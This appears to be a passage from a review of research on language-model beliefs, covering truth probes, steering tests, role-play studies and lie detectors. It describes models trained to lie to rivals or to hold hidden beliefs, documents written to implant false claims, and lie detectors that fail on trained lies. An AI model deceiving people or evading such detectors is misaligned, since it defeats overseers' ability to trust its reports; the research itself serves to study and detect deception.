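Interpretationists hold that a system can have beliefs without having any particular internal state. On the version that Smolin and Wilder take from the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. By this test, the strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's experiments have degrees of belief about kidney disease and werewolves, because one number per case predicted most of their decisions.

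Freedman and Toni defend a similar but weaker claim. They attribute "superficial belief" to a model whose choices follow stable priorities, even if the model cannot reliably identify which priority mattered. On this view, a false report of its reasons is evidence that the model lacks self-knowledge, but not that it lacks the priorities.

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal a language model's beliefs. Economists can infer a person's beliefs by offering a choice between a dollar if one event happens and a dollar if another does, but a model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. Smolin and Wilder's later results weaken this objection, because GPT-5.6 Terra followed the odds closely even though their bets paid nothing. A model that follows instructions can act on the payoffs in a prompt without wanting money, but inferring its beliefs from its choices then depends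 on whether it has adopted the goal it was given.

The two views differ most over a model that behaves predictably but has no unified representation of truth. An interpretationist can credit it with beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that it would have beliefs in some sense, but no unified belief-like representation that a probe could read.

They also differ in how they treat inconsistency. Smolin and Wilder note that people also give different answers to equivalent questions and break the rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder therefore ask whether a model's behaviour is regular enough to predict by attributing beliefs to it, and conclude that even some weaker models with strong framing effects can usefully be described as having degrees of belief.

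### Is there anything stable to measure?

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that being trained to predict the next word does not prevent a language model from knowing things. They say that sceptics who think it does confuse a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, and people came to track the truth in some areas because that helped them reproduce. Training models to predict text could likewise favour those that represent which claims are true. Such representations are therefore possible, but only experiments can show whether a given model has them.

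Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, looked for them in ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They took true and false statements and added typos, changed the word order, negated them or translated them into French and Spanish. To measure how unfamiliar the resulting text was to a model, they used its perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −average log-probability per token )

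A perplexity of 20 means the tokens were about as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. The researchers then trained a new probe on each altered dataset, so a fall in its AUC could not come from applying a probe to wording it was not trained on.

For Llama 3.1 8B, all three readouts had an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple original statements, but got worse as perplexity rose. The relative probability of the answers "true" and "false" deteriorated faster than the two kinds of probe, with a standardised slope of −0.64 compared with −0.43 and −0.46. On MMLU, the decline remained even among questions that the model had answered correctly.

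Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow and tied to familiar phrasing. But a person may fail to judge a badly garbled sentence and still have all their beliefs. The model may hold a stable answer but fail to connect it with an unfamiliar statement, or it may have an answer only for the familiar wording. Either way, a reading from one wording may not hold for another, so it does not meet the coherence standard.

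### What else a truth direction could track

The first well-known failure of truth probes was on negated statements. Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 training data included claims such as "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated ones. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not solve the problem, and CCS was not robust to negation either. A probe that had learned to recognise words that belong together would make this mistake, because "Paris" and "capital of France" also occur together in the false sentence "Paris is not the capital of France".

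Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found an explanation that does not require giving up on a general truth direction. They describe the hidden state h of a statement as

h ≈ μ + τg + τpk

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The direction k does so in affirmative statements and points the other way in negated ones.

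A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns something close to g + k, because there the average true and false states differ by 2(g + k). In negated statements they differ by 2(g − k). Along the probe's direction, the gap between true and false negated statements is therefore

2(g + k) · (g − k) = 2(|g|² − |k|²)

If g and k have equal length, the gap is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If k is longer, the probe tends to rank false negated statements above true ones.

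Training on both kinds of statement lets us separate the two directions. In Llama 3 8B, g alone distinguished true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98, and it also worked on German sentences and on statements joined by "and" or "or". Bürger and colleagues found the same two-part structure in models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that the choice of language model may matter more than the choice of probe. However, it counts any AUC above 0.5 on negated statements as successful generalisation, which is far too low a threshold for reading an individual answer.

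Solving the problem with negation leaves other properties that usually go along with truth. After training for honesty, a model is more likely to write true answers than false ones, and a true answer usually does what the user asked. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three tests that pull these properties apart:

- In the likelihood test, the prompt contains examples in which a scoring rule rewards wrong answers, so the model is more likely to give a wrong answer next.
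- In the persona test, the prompt asks the model to play someone who privately believes a falsehood, such as 7 × 6 = 13, without telling it to say so.
- In the compliance test, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The correct answer comes in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets.

A probe should have an AUC near 1 on all three if it tracks truth and near 0 if it tracks the competing property. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

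| What the probe learned from | Likelihood | Persona | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Statements plus orders to answer wrongly | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

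The last row shows the researchers' own probe. Its training data included questions for which the system prompt required the wrong answer, so answering truthfully conflicted with following the prompt. The researchers designed the training to remove these particular confusions, so the probe's perfect scores are unsurprising. Every earlier probe scored below chance on at least one test.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how the same confusion can make a model seem to have erased the truth. A prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report the true bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. If researchers train a probe only on conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so the labels cannot determine which one the probe follows. In conversations with rivals the two are opposites, so a probe with an AUC of a for the true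 bit has an AUC of exactly 1 − a for the prescribed answer.

For a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to lie to every rival, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUC of 0.006 for the true bit at the last layer, which is equivalent to 0.994 for the prescribed answer. This low score does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth, because a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals recovered the true bit perfectly. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt stated the bit, it may only have detected a retained copy of the input. Its success therefore shows that the information was still present, but not that the model believed it.

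### Information that a model may not use

To find out whether a model uses the information that a probe recovers, researchers have to change the hidden state. If patching in the state for a false statement in place of the state for a true one changes the answer, something in the copied state affects it. Steering instead adds a chosen direction d with strength α:

h′ = h + αd

Patching copies a hidden state that the model produced itself, but that state may not fit the computation it is copied into. Steering isolates one direction but can create a state the model would never produce on its own.

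Marks and Tegmark used an intervention of this kind in 2023. They asked models whether statements were true, altered the hidden states along a supposed truth direction, and measured how the probabilities of "True" and "False" changed. Herrmann and Levinstein count a systematic change as evidence of use, but such a change has another possible explanation. At the last layer, apart from any final rescaling, steering changes the log-odds between the two words by

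α(w_True − w_False) · d

A direction that only raises the probability of the word "True" would therefore pass the test without representing whether anything is true. Steering at an earlier layer could have the same effect indirectly.

A more convincing test would change the model's goal while keeping the edit the same. If an edit makes a model treat "Paris is in France" as false, an honest model should become more likely to deny the statement, and a model instructed to lie should become more likely to affirm it. A direction that only promotes the word "True" or "False" would shift both models' answers the same way. The umbrella example is similar because the edited fact affects advice that contains neither word.

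Even these tests are hard to interpret, because nobody knows in detail how a model combines a belief with its goals and instructions. Tests of grammar are much easier to interpret, because grammar gives clearer predictions than most beliefs do. For example, if researchers change the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to continue with "is".

A model may use a representation even when an intervention on it fails, because the model may store the same information at several positions or layers and rely on the copies that the researchers left alone. The small effect of steering on δ in Zhang and colleagues' experiment counts against that direction, but it does not rule out a belief elsewhere.

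### Who holds the belief?

A model can give a scientist's answer in one conversation and a conspiracy theorist's in the next. A belief could belong to the trained model, which stays the same across conversations, to the model together with the text of one conversation, or to the character the model is playing. Researchers have to choose among these before they can say whether a reading is right.

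Von Klinski and colleagues take a model's beliefs to be those of the ordinary assistant, not those of a character it plays. They define a default belief as an answer the assistant gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and they check consistency by sampling five replies to each question. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat, even though the character believes it. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because the user receives the same false claim whether or not the model is playing a character.

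In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true. They used ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five general character types from the same periods. For each, they wrote 120 statements that the character would have believed and 120 on matching topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light. All the statements are false, so a difference in how the model represents the two sets should reflect the character's view.

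The researchers induced the characters in four ways:

- a system prompt describing the character;
- up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt;
- fine-tuning (further training) on 300 answers given in character;
- Open Character Training, which also trains the model on a written account of the character's outlook and on self-descriptions.

For comparison, they trained other models on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice. This can make a model behave badly in many unrelated ways, an effect called emergent misalignment.

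The study measured belief with a truth probe and two behavioural tests. The probe's scores were rescaled so that false statements averaged 0 and true statements averaged 1. In the challenge test, the model made a false claim and was then shown the message "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the reasoning test, it answered a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

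| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Ordinary role-play changed the model's statements much more than the probe's readings. After fine-tuning on 300 answers, the model defended claims only 14.2% of the time when they were false but believed by its character, compared with 64.9% when they were true and acceptable to the character. It often withdrew a false claim while still speaking in character, so it had not simply stopped playing the role. Prompting alone also left the probe's readings largely unchanged.

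The rows are not fully comparable. The misaligned model's probe figure comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, while its behavioural figures cover a wider mixture of false claims. Elsewhere, Sturgeon and colleagues report the +0.124 for Open Character Training as a difference between believed and rejected falsehoods at another layer. It is therefore safer to conclude that Open Character Training changed behaviour about as much as emergent misalignment did than to compare the probe scores exactly.

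The probe may also respond to plausibility. Falsehoods that the character believed scored 0.43 on the scale from false to true after the 300-answer training, which had raised them by only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before the model learned to play any character. Many were once respectable scientific claims, and they may sound more plausible than the false statements that set the zero point. Measuring the rise removes this initial difference, but a score could still rise because the claim had become more plausible in context.

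Fine-tuning can change the truth direction, so Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. Jayabahu found that retraining can itself create apparent differences. On 14 versions of a prompt, separately trained probes had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while one fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. In the role-play study, the original probe showed at least as large a rise under emergent misalignment, so retraining did not create that effect. But the original probe did not confirm that Open Character Training lowered the scores of modern truths that the characters would have rejected. The behavioural evidence for that change is stronger, since the trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

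The probe read statements placed in the user's message, so it did not test claims the model had produced itself. Moving the statements to the assistant's message changed the results little. Von Klinski and colleagues used 8,916 replies written by three models, half of them in character as flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other people with false beliefs. They then placed the assistant's true answers and the character's false ones after the same character prompt. Their new probe still separated the two in Llama 3.3 70B with an AUC of 0.976, while the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.328. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests of competing properties almost perfectly but scored 0.171 with the character prompts, so it must also respond to something the three tests did not cover.

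Both studies suggest that the assistant's view of a settled fact usually remains readable while the model plays a character, so it is reasonable to attribute such beliefs to the trained model. The case is weaker for political or moral opinions, because training may have left no default answer beneath the role. The estimates in Smolin and Wilder's experiments depended heavily on the reasoning a model had just written. Estimates like these are often better attributed to the model in one conversation than to the trained model in general.

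### Testing a method on a belief that researchers know

To validate a readout, researchers need a model whose belief they know independently. They can create one by training a model to give wrong answers in marked contexts. Mallen and Belrose introduced such "quirky" models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). The models make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt and otherwise answer normally.

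The test trains a probe only on prompts without "Bob" and applies it to prompts with the name. If the probe finds the correct answer while the model writes the wrong one, it has not merely learned to predict the output. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats the experiment with a different type of model and reports that linear probes can do this.

The method could have failed, because the correct answer and the model's answer largely agree on the training prompts. Jayabahu's ally-trained probe had the same kind of training data, and at the last layer it matched the prescribed answer. At earlier layers, it recovered the true bit perfectly in several of the models that lied. Whether a method passes may therefore depend on the layer, and a researcher who does not know the right answer cannot choose the layer from the results.

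Quirky models separate what a model knows from what it says, but the knowledge the probe recovers is still true. A probe could therefore pass by detecting truth, or even what most people accept, without measuring anything specific to this model. Researchers can test for this with implanted facts, by training the model on documents that present an invented claim as fact. A readout of the model's belief should then classify the claim as true, while one that tracks the real world should classify it as false.

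*Believe It or Not* (2025) examines how deeply models come to believe such claims. In one experiment, the researchers had Claude improve a set of poor training documents in different ways. Stating the claim more directly and making the documents consistent with the same invented world strengthened the effect considerably. The documents' realism and the apparent credibility of their sources mattered much less. Sturgeon and colleagues, who adapted their challenge and reasoning tests from this work, summarise its main result as mixed, because implanted claims can behave much like genuine knowledge but those that contradict basic facts about the world remain fragile.

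Researchers have to confirm that the model believes an implanted claim before using that claim to judge a probe. If the model repeats the claim but abandons it when challenged, a probe reading of "false" might be correct. Behavioural tests can confirm the belief, but researchers are then judging the probe against a behavioural definition of belief.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared lies requested by a prompt with lies told by 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. These beliefs showed up in the models' written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. Across 31 models, four detectors did better on requested lies as model capability increased. On the 13 trained models, every detector based on hidden states or token probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82,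 partly because the selection of models had favoured beliefs that appear in such reasoning.

If a detector can fail when researchers move from requested lies to trained ones, a detector that works on implanted beliefs may also fail on beliefs that form in ordinary training. Fine-tuning implants a belief over a short period, using documents written for that purpose, and may leave a more distinct trace in the hidden states. The documents also work best when they state the claim directly and agree with one another. Ordinary text about assisted dying or redistribution does neither, because its writers argue for opposing conclusions and often attach conditions. A model trained on it may represent many people's positions without settling on one of its own, and no existing test with implanted facts shows what a probe would output for such a model.
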